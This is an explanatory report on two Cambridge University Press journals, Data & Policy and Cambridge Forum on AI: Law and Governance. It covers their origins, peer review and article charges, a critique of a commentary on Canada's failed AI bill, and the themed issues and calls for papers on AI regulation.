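# Data &amp; Policy and Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance: two Cambridge University Press journals on AI governance

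## How Data &amp; Policy began, how it works and who pays for it

Data & Policy and Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance are academic journals from Cambridge University Press that publish research on how governments and other institutions govern artificial intelligence (AI), and how they should. Data & Policy dates from June 2019 and covers data science in government generally, with AI as a growing part of its contents. Cambridge Forum published its first issue in January 2025 and covers only AI. Both journals use peer review: editors send each submitted paper to other specialists, who advise on whether to accept it and what to change. Both are also open access, so anyone can read the articles for free, usually under a licence that also allows reuse. Because readers don't pay, the money has to come from the author's side, usually through an article processing charge (APC), a fee paid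 by the author or by someone on the author's behalf.

### From a conference to a journal

*Data & Policy*, the older journal, grew out of a conference. The Data for Policy community, a loose network of academics, officials and people from companies and charities, started in October 2014. Data and the methods for analysing them had become plentiful, but public bodies often failed to use them in the public interest, and this motivated the community's founding, according to *Unleashing collective intelligence for public decision-making* (Engin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024). The first conference, called "Policy-making in the Big Data Era", took place at the University of Cambridge in June 2015. It was small, and Zeynep Engin, the computer scientist who founded the series, later told a volunteer that the speakers had also been the audience, according to *Volunteering at the 2017 Data for Policy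 conference*, a blog post from the Data Science Campus of Britain's Office for National Statistics.

By 2017 the conference had moved to London and drew more than 200 people. Its theme that year was "Government by Algorithm?". Speakers discussed what would happen to government hierarchies once AI, blockchain and networked sensors let public bodies automate their work, and whether many officials would lose their jobs. The organisers then set up Data for Policy CIC, a community interest company, which is a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit a community. Endole, a commercial company directory, dates the company to 14 February 2018 in its entry *Data For Policy C.I.C*. The organisers held no conference in 2018.

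The journal followed on 10 June 2019, the day before the fourth conference opened at University College London (UCL). Its founding editors were Engin, then at UCL, Jon Crowcroft of the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, and Stefaan Verhulst of The Governance Lab at New York University. All three still head Data & Policy in 2026. The CIC runs the conference, manages the community around it and helps to develop the journal, which Cambridge University Press publishes. The two organisations work closely together. For example, *Data for Policy 2025 (DfP’25)* (Giest and Klievink, 2025), the book of abstracts for that year's meeting in The Hague, lists two of the publisher's staff under conference management.

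Engin and colleagues counted 650 submissions to the conferences from 1,530 authors in 73 countries as of June 2023. Newer totals are hard to find. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Data for Policy 2026 (DfP'26)* (2026) announced the tenth edition for Barcelona in September 2026, with the theme "Governance of/with AI".

Most of this history comes from insiders, as the 2024 account discloses. Its five authors were the three editors-in-chief, the journal's community manager and its publisher at Cambridge. Six of the seven reviewers led or advised the journal's subject committees, the seventh came from outside them, and authors and reviewers knew one another's identities. This gives little reason to doubt the dates and places, but a phrase like "prominent global community" deserves less weight than it would from an outsider. At least one figure also looks too high. The account reports over 200 delegates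 at each of the seven conferences up to 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Engin's own recollection of 2015.

### The editors' case in 2019

Verhulst, Engin and Crowcroft (2019) began their launch editorial in *Data & Policy* by claiming that climate change, inequality and the movement of refugees were straining the capacity of governments, which needed both new solutions and new ways of finding them. They argued that data could help at every stage of policy, from deciding what deserves attention to designing, enforcing and evaluating policies, but that the policy world lagged behind business and most projects remained isolated trials.

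The editors gave several reasons for the lag. Officials often do not know what data science can do, and few have the technical skills to do it. Good, relevant data is scarce, and much of the useful data sits with private companies or inside separate departments. Public anger at the way some companies handled consumer data had made officials wary. Policy people and technical people hold different concepts and values, and they seldom meet. The editors also conceded that little research showed that data improves policy, so advocates had little evidence with which to persuade officials.

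Other problems concern method. When software reaches a result through steps that nobody can inspect, others cannot trace or reproduce the result. Analysts may mistake correlation for causation. Large historical datasets carry the biases of the people who made the original decisions, and a system that learns from them can amplify those biases. The editors raised these now-standard worries about AI before the arrival of large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT.

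In response, the editors wanted a theory of "policy–data interactions". Theories of data management, privacy and fairness already existed, but they had developed in reaction to the commercial use of data. Crowcroft had also co-written a 2014 manifesto on human–data interaction, which sought to reduce the imbalance of power in systems that hold data about people. For government, Verhulst and colleagues called for a "consistent, symmetric approach" to systems of policy and systems of data. They did not explain the symmetry, but the natural reading is that data changes how officials make policy, while policy sets the terms on which anyone may collect and use data. On that reading, a journal about using data in government can also publish articles on regulating AI. The theory remains a project, and the journal's home page in 2026 still lists promoting it as an aim.

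The editors also wrote in the editorial that "Data & Policy is about policy making; it is not about politics." They promised to stay ideologically neutral, look for what works and ask how others could repeat it. That promise is easier to keep for a traffic forecast than for a law on AI, because people disagree about whom such a law should protect and whom it should burden, and what works depends on the answer. The editors described themselves as advocates of using more data, but they rejected blind use and told readers to expect sceptical articles too.

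### What the journal prints and how papers get in

Data & Policy publishes articles one at a time as they become ready, rather than in conventional issues, and editors gather some of them into special collections on a subject. Anyone may submit, with or without a link to the conference. The journal's guide for authors, *Preparing your materials*, lists six types of article, with suggested lengths.

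| Type | What it is for | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Research article | A rigorous study of how data science can inform or affect policy | 8,000 words |
| Commentary | A shorter discussion of a problem within the journal's scope | 4,000 words |
| Translational article | Moving knowledge from research into practice, or from practice into research | 6,000 words |
| Data paper | A description of an open dataset that others could reuse | 8,000 words |
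| Data & Policy Report | A survey of part of the field, by invitation only | 8,000 words |
| Conference paper | A full paper from the Data for Policy conference | 6,000 words |

Authors must include a policy significance statement below the abstract. It explains in 120 words why the research matters to policymakers, using language that a broad audience can follow. The editors introduced it because they thought the policy and technical communities lacked a common vocabulary. Since authors write the statement themselves, it shows why they consider the work relevant but is not evidence that a policymaker has found it useful.

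Authors must also include a data availability statement, which explains where the data behind the findings came from and how others can get them. They do not have to publish the data. A researcher who used records licensed from a third party, for example, can say so and name the restriction. Readers then know whether they can check the result, even if they cannot. Articles that link to open data and materials earn a badge. Separate statements cover funding and competing interests, and a paper without a competing interests statement does not go to review. Authors may use AI tools if they declare it, but they cannot list a tool as an author.

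Review is single-blind, so reviewers know who wrote the paper but authors don't know who reviewed it. At least two reviewers read each submission, under Data & Policy's *Instructions for peer reviewers*. The three editors-in-chief give final approval. The editors fast-track a few papers a year because the work is already well advanced or the subject is urgent. Reviewers of these papers skip the detailed comments and consider only whether the analysis supports the findings and whether the paper merits publication.

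Data & Policy's *Data for Policy Conference Papers* describes an earlier arrangement in which conference papers went through another round of peer review before the journal accepted them. Since 2023, authors of full papers have submitted them directly through the journal's system, and a single decision applies to both the journal and the conference, so neither can accept a paper that the other rejects. This saves authors months and spares reviewers a second reading. It also removes a second check and asks the same two people to judge both a paper's soundness and its potential to stimulate debate at a meeting, which are different qualities. Authors who bring only an extended abstract to the conference can also submit a full paper to the journal.

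The journal's impact factor for 2024 was 2.7, meaning that its recent articles were cited roughly 2.7 times each that year on average. This puts it in the second quartile of the public administration category.

### Six subject areas, and where AI regulation belongs

In 2021 the editors divided the journal's field into six areas, which the conference also uses. Authors choose an area when they submit, and each area has a committee of editors who handle manuscripts and, in principle, encourage new work.

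Area 1 covers digital change in governance generally, including public services, open government and democratic deliberation. Area 2 covers the technologies themselves, from machine learning to "digital twins", which are computer models of physical systems such as cities. Area 3, "Policy & Literacy for Data", covers the law and management of data and related technologies, and public understanding of them. Area 4 covers ethics, equity and trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and the certification of systems. Area 5 covers algorithmic governance, and Area 6 covers global challenges such as pandemics, migration and climate change.

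Under the editors' scheme, work on AI regulation belongs in Area 3, though a newcomer would probably look for it in Area 5. Area 3 covers what Engin and colleagues call the governance of algorithms, which means controlling how algorithms behave. They mention the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, under that heading. Area 5 covers algorithmic governance, which they define as the use of algorithms to govern, as when software helps to decide who gets credit, who gets a job interview or how long a convicted person spends in prison. If a city used software to rank housing applications, a study of how its staff work with the software would belong in Area 5, and one on what the law should require of the software's maker would go in Area 3.

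The line is less clear in use than on paper. The author guide's list for Area 5 includes good governance "through/with/by/of algorithms", but the 2024 account had moved governance "of" algorithms elsewhere. A paper on whether regulators should demand explanations from an AI system could go to Area 3 as law or to Area 4 as transparency. Engin and colleagues accept this and say they apply the scheme with some flexibility. Readers will therefore not find all the journal's work on regulating AI in a single area.

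### Who pays

The APC for an article in Data & Policy in 2026 is the publisher's standard rate of £2,610, or $3,655, plus tax, according to Cambridge University Press' *2026 Journals Collections Price List* (2026). A University of Zurich database of journals lists £1,740 and $2,590 for 2025 under Data & Policy's serial number, though the entry also links to a different Cambridge journal, apparently by mistake. If those figures are right, the charge rose by half in pounds and by about 41 per cent in dollars.

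The fee helps pay for peer review, copy-editing, typesetting and hosting the article online, according to Cambridge University Press' *Gold Open Access journals*. ("Gold" means that the article is open access in the journal itself, rather than through a copy in a university repository.) Cambridge charges the fee only after the editors have accepted a paper. Editors and reviewers take no part in billing and cannot grant waivers, which is meant to keep an author's ability to pay from influencing the decision to publish.

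After accepting a paper, Cambridge first checks whether the university of the corresponding author, who deals with the journal, has a read-and-publish agreement. Under such a contract, the university's library pays the publisher for both reading access and its own authors' open-access articles. In most cases the agreement covers the whole cost and the author pays nothing. Jisc, which negotiates for Britain's universities, has an agreement with Cambridge for 2026 to 2029. The ESAC Initiative, which keeps a public register of these contracts, lists it as more expensive than the previous one.

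This kind of cover can also run out. The Danish universities' agreement allows 88 open-access articles across the country in 2026, according to *Cambridge University Press (CUP)*, a notice from the Technical University of Denmark's library. After that, Danish authors get a 20 per cent discount, which would leave £2,088 to pay at Data & Policy's rate.

The main support for authors in poorer countries is the *Cambridge Open Equity Initiative*, which Cambridge University Press began in 2023. The publisher and contributing libraries pool money to cover the full publishing charge for corresponding authors in more than 100 low- and middle-income countries. These authors, including independent researchers, qualify automatically when their paper is accepted. The scheme has paid for over 600 articles across all of Cambridge's journals.

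Research4Life, an older partnership between publishers and United Nations agencies, now covers some of the countries that the newer equity initiative leaves out. Cambridge University Press' *Funding open access publication* lists eleven "Group A" countries and territories, including Ghana and Lebanon, where authors pay nothing. Authors in the five "Group B" countries (Botswana, Colombia, Egypt, Georgia and Namibia) pay half, or £1,305, and may request a full waiver. India, Brazil and Indonesia are not on either list or covered by the equity initiative, so an author there without a grant or an institutional agreement has to ask for help.

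If the body that funded the research also pays APCs, Cambridge expects the author to use that money. An author with no agreement, no country scheme and no grant can fill in a form to request a discount or a full waiver at any point in the process, even after acceptance.

The journal's sponsors fund that last provision. At the launch, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, and UCL pledged money so that unfunded researchers could publish, according to *Journal explores impact of data science on government policy* in Research Information. The journal's open access guidance now lists the Turing Institute, the Office for National Statistics and the Gates Foundation as sponsors, while another page of the Data & Policy site still lists UCL instead of the foundation. Some of these sponsors have close ties to the journal. Crowcroft holds a post at the Turing Institute,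 and the director of the statistics office's Data Science Campus sits on the journal's advisory board. The sponsors' money also supports the conference.

Suppose the editors accept three papers in 2026. The first has a corresponding author at a British university that is part of the Jisc agreement. Once she confirms her affiliation, the agreement covers the charge and she pays nothing. Her university has already paid through its share of the national fee.

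The second author teaches in Malawi, which the equity initiative covers automatically, so neither he nor his university pays. EIFL, a non-profit that negotiates with publishers for libraries in developing and transition countries, confirms in *Cambridge University Press APCs for open access publishing* that publication is free for Malawi under terms that run to the end of 2027. Under the same terms, he would pay half the charge if he taught in Botswana.

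The third author is an independent researcher in London with no grant. No agreement covers her and Britain is not on any list, so she starts with the full charge of £2,610 plus tax. Unlike the other two, she has to request a waiver by submitting a form, and Cambridge decides whether to grant it. She has good reason to expect one, because the publisher tells authors that none of them "will face a financial barrier to publication in this journal" and the sponsors' fund exists for people in her position.

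## What Data &amp; Policy has published on regulating AI

The editors of Data & Policy told readers at the launch to expect sceptical articles, and a commentary on Canada's failed AI bill is a good example. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, argued that the government designed the bill around economic growth and that the resulting faults delayed it until it died. Both work in the geography department of McGill University in Montreal. Their argument relies on government documents, press reports and other people's research, and the article presents no new data.

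### The bill and how it died

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as one of three parts of Bill C-27. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the other two would have updated the privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties under that law. AIDA was Canada's first attempt to regulate general-purpose AI systems and "high-impact" ones, roughly those that could seriously harm people. An AI and Data Commissioner would have enforced it. The minister in charge of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which drafted the bill, would have appointed the commissioner and decided how much authority to give them.

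The bill moved slowly. Many critics wanted Parliament to separate AIDA from the privacy measures or drop it, and the minister surprised members of a parliamentary committee by announcing amendments orally at their first meeting on the bill. The committee was still reviewing the text clause by clause on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ended the session, so the bill died without passing. Before the April election, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) pointed out that any future AI law would have to start over under the next government.

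### Four criticisms

Brandusescu and Sieber judge AIDA by "shared prosperity", meaning economic gains that reach most people. They doubt that AI will produce such gains by itself, and they think a department devoted to economic development should not have written the law.

Brandusescu and Sieber first challenge the claim in the preamble to Bill C-27 that public trust in the digital economy is key to its growth and to a more inclusive Canada. They argue that trust guarantees neither, since the public supplies the data while companies collect most of the profit. They cite a poll in which 54 per cent of Canadians rejected AI innovation and 17 per cent embraced it. They also argue that people on low incomes have good reason for distrust, because they are the most likely to lose jobs to automation or come under surveillance. This is a fair objection to the government's reasoning, but it has little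 bearing on the bill's rules, which could be sound even if the preamble is weak.

The criticism of ISED's two roles is stronger, because it concerns powers that the bill would have created. ISED's mandate is to make Canadian industry more productive and competitive, and AIDA would also have made it responsible for regulating part of that industry. Brandusescu and Sieber argue that departments with both jobs inevitably favour promotion. Their main comparison is nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends independence in judging safety and enforcing standards. If the commissioner had wanted to act against a promising Canadian company, the authority to do so would have depended on a minister whose department was meant to help such companies grow.

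The paper reports that ISED held 30 round tables with 580 participants in 2018, but these concerned a general digital strategy, four years before any federal bill mentioned AI. ISED held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. Afterwards it held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27, all by invitation, and only nine (less than 3 per cent) included members of civil society. That imbalance is hard to dismiss, although the figures come from an earlier critic of the bill and a count of meetings does not show who changed the text.

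Brandusescu and Sieber's last criticism is that AIDA left out workers. Among these workers they include content moderators in poorer countries, whose work for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok exposes them to traumatic material, and freelance writers and artists, whose work companies use to train AI without clear legal consequences. They say neither the original bill nor the amendments addressed workers' rights or copyright. A Canadian AI law could protect employees in Canada from unfair software far more easily than it could improve working conditions in a country such as Kenya, but the article does not separate the two tasks.

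### Three recommendations

Brandusescu and Sieber first recommend making both government and business accountable. Departments other than ISED should lead the drafting, and a separate body should monitor compliance. Outside auditors should get access to the inside of an AI system and test it with their own data. Companies would pay for the audits by putting part of their profits into a trust. They would also post bonds against future harm, as mining companies do for cleaning up their waste. Brandusescu and Sieber want fuller disclosure of lobbying and new taxes on technology companies, and they suggest that governments could turn some makers of large AI models into public utilities.

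For workers, they propose data unions, which would bargain over the use of people's data, and workers' councils with a say over AI. They also propose that Canada bar AI companies that take part in human rights abuses abroad.

Finally, they want a legal right to public participation at every stage, from the design of a system to its withdrawal. Governments could use citizens' juries or assemblies and pay the members, so that people without money or spare time can take part. Participants would need real influence, including over whether to ban a technology such as facial recognition.

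The proposals for an independent regulator and outside audits follow directly from the criticism of ISED. Those on taxes and public utilities need a separate defence, which a short commentary has little room for. The article does not estimate what the proposals would cost or how large the bonds should be.

### Did these faults kill the bill?

According to the abstract, the missed opportunities "so delayed the Act that it died". This requires that they caused the delay and that the delay killed the Act. The second part holds up to a point, since a bill passed by the end of 2024 would have survived prorogation. But 25 other bills died on the same day, whatever their merits, and Trudeau's resignation set the date.

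The link between the faults and the delay is weaker. Brandusescu and Sieber show that many people criticised AIDA and that the committee needed many meetings, but not which criticisms took up the time. They report objections from businesses as well as from academics and civil society, and businesses are unlikely to have held out for stronger workers' rights. Of the four faults, thin consultation is the most likely cause of delay. AIDA took Canadian AI researchers and practitioners by surprise, so Parliament heard objections that could have come out beforehand. But a proper consultation would also have taken time, as Brandusescu and Sieber concede.

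Putting three laws in one bill may have mattered as much. Other parties and industry supported parts of the privacy reform, which had to wait while the committee argued about AI. An analysis on the legal website Mondaq also objected that AIDA did not cover the public sector and might partly exceed the federal government's constitutional powers, for example if applied to a professor doing basic AI research. But a constitutional weakness mainly endangers a law after it passes, and does not by itself explain why AIDA never passed.

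Later events give the paper's argument some support. AIDA died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but the Liberals remained in power under Mark Carney and could have reintroduced it. They brought back privacy reform as a separate bill and did not revive AIDA, which suggests that the AI part had become a burden. The government may have had different reasons from those in the paper, since ministers may simply have wanted less regulation.

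### What Canada has done since

The Canadian government published a five-year strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It aims to speed up the adoption of AI and build public trust, but it announces no single AI law to replace AIDA, according to Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). Lawyers interviewed for Mach's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (2026) expected safeguards to come through several laws instead. Over 11,000 Canadians took part in the consultation on the strategy (Baker McKenzie, 2026), compared with 580 in 2018.

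Two bills followed in the same month. Bill C-34 would ban social media accounts for children under 16 and require AI chatbot companies to act "responsibly". The companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules, many of which have not been written yet. In *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet and the commission. By early November the bill had reached a committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026).

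Bill C-36 would replace the privacy law for businesses, with penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue. It was still before Parliament in mid-September, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026). The bill would also move enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner, who answers to Parliament, to the new commission of five cabinet appointees. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator*, called this a serious loss of independence and said it required extended public consultation. The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, welcomed the bill's protections but wanted to assess it before advising Parliament, according to JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026).

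The commentary has held up well on this point. In *Fix Bill C-36*, the campaign group OpenMedia objects that the commission would report to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, whose job includes attracting foreign investors in AI. Brandusescu and Sieber made the same complaint about ISED. They drew on OpenMedia's earlier work, so this is not independent confirmation, but the government has clearly not settled who should regulate an industry that it also promotes. Solomon has also turned to international rules. On 3 December 2026 he called for a global AI safety board, as reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

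### Taking sides, and ten months of review

The journal's editors promised to cover policy making and stay out of politics. Brandusescu and Sieber attack a government bill, say that AI laws tend to "privilege the few", and want to tax technology companies. Part of this fits the promise, since they do not endorse a party and readers of any political persuasion can consider whether a regulator should depend on a minister. The case for a new tax, however, rests on a view about who deserves the gains from AI, which peer reviewers cannot settle by checking the sources. The editors could more realistically promise that the journal takes no side than expect the same of every article.

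The article's timing is another difficulty. The journal received the manuscript on 31 May 2024, when AIDA was still before Parliament. The revised version dates from 16 January 2025, ten days after prorogation, and by then the article had changed from criticizing the bill to explaining why it failed. The claim that the bill's faults caused it to fail must have been added in revision, which left little time to test it against other explanations. The editors accepted the article on 4 April, 24 days before the election, and its advice on "a future AI act" assumed a kind of law that the next government chose not to propose.

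Ten months is not unreasonable for peer review, and the revision kept the article from being out of date when it was published. But a parliamentary committee could not have used it while the bill was pending, unless a draft had circulated.

### Narrower articles on AI

Other AI articles in Data & Policy cover narrower subjects than national laws. One research commentary is about who should be in charge when several organisations train a model together through federated learning. Each organisation trains the model on its own data and sends only the results, usually to a central server. Hospitals could build a shared diagnostic model this way without handing over patient records, but someone would have to run the server and set the rules.

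The study used an expert workshop, follow-up interviews with specialists and practitioners, and a review of real applications to build a framework with three layers: the data market, the infrastructure and ownership. The framework leads to two main arrangements. A consortium can govern the system jointly where organisations cooperate, and a company can run it in-house where they compete. The framework helps an organisation choose a structure in advance, but the study did not test whether those structures work better than others.

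A commentary on the 2025 Philippine elections covers AI as both a source of false political content and a defence against it. It compares the Philippines with Taiwan and India, which also have lively democracies, heavy internet use and recent trouble with election misinformation. It describes how people have used AI to manipulate political narratives and what countermeasures each place has tried. Case studies like this can give election officials ideas, but they cannot show how many voters a fake video misled or whether a countermeasure changed the result.

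The third article reports an experiment in which two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, created and answered 14 exams based on an undergraduate textbook in Pacific Studies. Each exam had four true-or-false, four multiple-choice and two short-answer questions. Each model answered every exam once with access to the textbook and once without, which gave 56 scores. The researchers compared the texts using several measures of similarity, including one that counts shared words.

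Both models did significantly better with the textbook, and GPT-4 Turbo consistently beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, especially on short answers. Much stronger models have since overtaken both, so the scores no longer show what AI can do in an exam. The measures had limits even then, because a wrong answer can share many words with a right one. The paper also recommends that universities check for bias and keep humans in charge of AI-assisted assessment, citing the EU AI Act and American risk guidelines. The experiment did not test these recommendations, though they may be sensible.

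### Special collections and use by policymakers

Several special collections in Data & Policy concern AI. The one on AI, ethics and policy governance in Africa is complete. Two others, on democratic decision-making "in Times of AI" and on generative AI for sound decision-making, are still open to new articles. Judging by their titles, these two are mainly about what happens when people use AI to make decisions, which the editors' scheme treats separately from the control of AI itself, so the African collection is a more obvious place to start for work on regulation. Another open collection covers the governance of health data for AI.

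There is no documented case so far of a legislator or regulator using one of the journal's AI articles. The dispute over Bill C-36 echoes the commentary on AIDA, but several groups had criticised ISED's two roles before Brandusescu and Sieber submitted their manuscript, so the similarity doesn't show that anyone used it. The journal's impact factor measures citations by other researchers, not use by legislators or regulators. A reference in a committee report, a regulator's guidance or the official explanation of a bill would be better evidence.

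## How Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance is organised

Data & Policy grew out of a conference community, but Cambridge University Press itself created Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance, which it owns and manages, according to the journal's *About this journal*. The journal belongs to Cambridge Forum, a series of open-access journals in the humanities and social sciences. Each journal covers one public issue and publishes themed issues, which are sets of articles on chosen subjects. In *Inspiring cross-disciplinary conversations, introducing Cambridge Forum*, the publisher said it wants papers without jargon so that people outside the author's discipline can read them.

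The first two journals in the series cover AI. The sister journal, Cambridge Forum on AI: Culture and Society, publishes research on AI's social and cultural effects, as well as studies that use AI as a research method. Cambridge University Press has since added journals on corporate climate governance and on technology in global affairs, and on its *Propose a journal* page it lists migration and food security among the topics it has considered.

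### Scope and editors

Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance covers the governance of AI, from legislation to ethics and good practice. It also takes articles on how that governance affects society, and on how lawyers, companies and others can use AI responsibly. Its scope therefore includes both a study of judges who draft judgments with AI and a study of what the law should require of the software's maker. Data & Policy would put those two papers in different subject areas. The journal is unconnected with the Institute for Law & AI's five-day event, the *Cambridge Forum on Law and AI* (2025).

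The founding editors-in-chief are Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence and Harvard University, Megan Ma of Stanford University, and Martin Ebers of the University of Tartu in Estonia and the Robotics & AI Law Society in Germany. All three still held the post in late 2025, according to the journal's *Editorial board* page. The editorial board under them had 20 members, 19 from universities and one from the law firm DLA Piper. Only one member worked in Africa and none in Latin America. That is a weakness in a journal that says it wants regional perspectives, because the board helps choose the subjects.

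### Was it the first?

In the launch announcement, Cambridge University Press called the journal "the first venue for considering the full spectrum of mechanisms" for overseeing and regulating AI. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Data & Policy, from the same publisher, already had subject areas for the law of algorithms and for their ethics and certification. Another Cambridge journal published a special issue on AI in March 2024, introduced by *The future of AI politics, policy, and business* (Best, Robles and Mallinson, 2024).

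Technology law journals had also covered the subject. *Law, Innovation and Technology* published an article on part of the EU AI Act in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. *Technology and Regulation* (TechReg) shares a board member with Cambridge Forum, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, as TechReg's *Editorial Team* page shows.

The closest competitor is the Journal of AI Law and Regulation (2026), a quarterly that also covers only AI. Its first volume dates from 2024, a year before Cambridge Forum's. Law is its main subject, but its third issue of 2026 also covers safety and ethics, and the editorial invites readers to treat AI as a moral taboo. Cambridge can fairly claim its format, a journal about AI alone that brings lawyers, ethicists, computer scientists and practitioners together on one subject at a time. This format is useful, but the announcement promised much more.

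### From proposal to published issue

Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance accepts a paper only if a guest editor has invited it or it answers an open call for a particular themed issue, whereas anyone can send Data & Policy a paper at any time. The guest editors are scholars who propose an issue and put it together.

Prospective guest editors can submit a proposal at any time of year. The editors-in-chief and the board choose among proposals by quality, originality, timeliness and range of perspectives, according to the journal's *Aims & scope*. Successful guest editors sign a contract with Cambridge University Press, which sets a timetable and pays them an honorarium. They then draw up a list of authors and topics, invite some papers and advertise for others.

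An open call normally runs for three to six months, and an issue normally has about eight papers plus an editorial. But one call for abstracts was open for only four weeks, two others were open for about seven months, and the first issue had 15 papers.

Guest editors may also bring authors together before the papers are final. The editors of the issue on courts planned a symposium in Rotterdam for authors whose abstracts they had accepted. The editors of the issue on private law enforcement planned two online workshops and promised written comments on the manuscripts.

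Peer review is double-anonymous, so authors and reviewers don't know one another's names. (Data & Policy conceals only the reviewers' names.) At least two people review each paper, and the journal tries to find one expert in the subject and one reader from another discipline, according to its *Review process* page. Both comment on the writing as well as the argument. An economist reviewing a lawyer's paper could point out, for example, that a passage on strict liability makes sense only to other lawyers. This suits a journal with readers from different disciplines, but the economist probably can't tell whether the paper gets the law right, so some papers may have only one reviewer who can.

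The guest editors read the reviews and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting the paper. An editor-in-chief makes the final decision. Authors can appeal if they have evidence of a serious factual error or a flaw in the process, but the appeal goes back to the editors-in-chief.

This gives guest editors a great deal of influence. They may invite an author, help improve the draft, choose the reviewers and then assess their reviews, and they know throughout whose paper it is. The main protections are the editor-in-chief's decision and a rule that at least one review come from outside the editorial board.

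The journal's rules for themed issues and its calls for papers do not mention any author charge or waiver specific to the journal. Authors should therefore expect Cambridge's general open-access arrangements to apply and check them before submitting.

### Policy papers, roundtables and replies

Cambridge Forum publishes long research articles, the main content of most law journals, typically at 6,000 to 10,000 words. Guest editors can mix these with shorter forms such as policy papers, which brief policymakers in no more than 4,000 words and rely on the author's expertise. Data & Policy instead asks every author for a 120-word statement for policymakers, which is easier to read than a policy paper but leaves little room for advice.

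Roundtable papers have the same limit and usually appear in a cluster. They might assess the state of a field, look back on an important event or compare research methods. Position papers argue for a view, and response papers answer them, so readers can follow a disagreement within one issue. The journal also publishes case studies, reviews of existing research and "reflections", which are personal views of 2,000 to 3,000 words.

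The first issue, *Comparative Perspectives on the Regulation of Large Language Models* (2025), made little use of this freedom. It consists of an editorial, 13 research articles, one position paper and one response paper. Their titles suggest that the response paper is not a reply to the position paper, since one explains how large language models work and the other discusses international standards.

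A later issue did better. It covered regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The issue combined research articles with case studies and policy papers, according to its editorial by Ruschemeier (2025), *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*. One of the policy papers, by Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem*, is ten pages long, short enough for an official to read in an hour. A research article in the same issue is 25 pages long and would probably take more than an hour.

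### The calls for papers

Between October 2024 and early 2026 the journal ran at least seven open calls for papers. *Automation and AI for Private Law Enforcement* (2024) covered whether AI could help consumers enforce their rights against powerful online companies. *Responsible AI in Public Administration* (2024) covered what responsible use of AI requires of public bodies and how they can achieve it. Its guest editors wanted papers that bring lawyers and ethicists together with technologists and business people.

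*Experimental Regulation for AI Governance* (2024) was the call for papers for the sandbox issue. *AI and The Corporation* (2024) invited work on company law, compliance and management. *Towards Trustworthy and Responsible AI in Adjudication* (2025) was about courts, where AI tools can already suggest wording for judgments or predict whether an offender will reoffend. *Human Rights and AI-Powered Content Moderation* (2025) dealt with the risk that automated systems remove lawful posts, especially those of minorities. *Rethinking Liability in the Age of AI* was about who should pay when an AI system causes harm. It came just after the European Union had revised its law on defective products and withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

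| Subject | Guest editors | Call closed | Published by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private law enforcement | Francesca Lagioia, Rūta Liepina, Irina Domurath, Giovanni Sartor | 1 November 2024 (abstracts) | No confirmed issue |
| Experimental regulation | Hannah Ruschemeier | 15 March 2025 (papers) | Yes, with an editorial in December 2025 |
| The corporation | Patrick J. O'Malley, Peter Underwood | 1 April 2025 (abstracts) | Yes, articles from 2026 |
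| Public administration | Jason Grant Allen, David Lo | 31 May 2025 (abstracts) | No confirmed issue |
| Courts | Shu Li, Helga Molbæk-Steensig, Alberto Quintavalla | 1 June 2025 (abstracts) | No confirmed issue |
| Content moderation | Joan Barata, Natalie Alkiviadou | 31 October 2025 (papers) | No confirmed issue |
| Liability | Martin Ebers, Monica Navarro-Michel | 28 February 2026 (papers) | No confirmed issue |

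Articles may have appeared even where there is "no confirmed issue", because the journal puts articles online separately. Those in the first issue came out over two months. The article numbers for 2025 reach at least 35, more than the first issue and the sandbox issue can account for.

Only the calls on experimental regulation and liability are mainly about rules for AI. The other five mostly concern what happens when companies, courts, officials or consumers use AI. The calls therefore cover AI legislation somewhat less than the journal's title suggests, although the first issue was entirely about regulation.

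### What themed issues gain and what they risk

The format worked well for the sandbox issue. The call for papers gave priority to case studies and invited work from outside law and outside the EU. The issue has contributions from law, economics and political science, with cases from Norway, Brazil, Israel and California. Readers can compare how different regulators handled the same idea, which would be much harder with ten articles spread over several years and journals.

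Deadlines may also speed up review. Longo and colleagues submitted their policy paper on 14 March 2025, and the journal accepted it five months later. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) took about as long, and *Directors’ duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence* (Ahern, 2026) took four and a half months. At Data & Policy, the commentary on Canada's AI bill spent ten months in review. Four papers are too few for a firm comparison. Review is also only part of the wait, since thirteen months passed between the opening of the sandbox call and the editorial that completed the issue.

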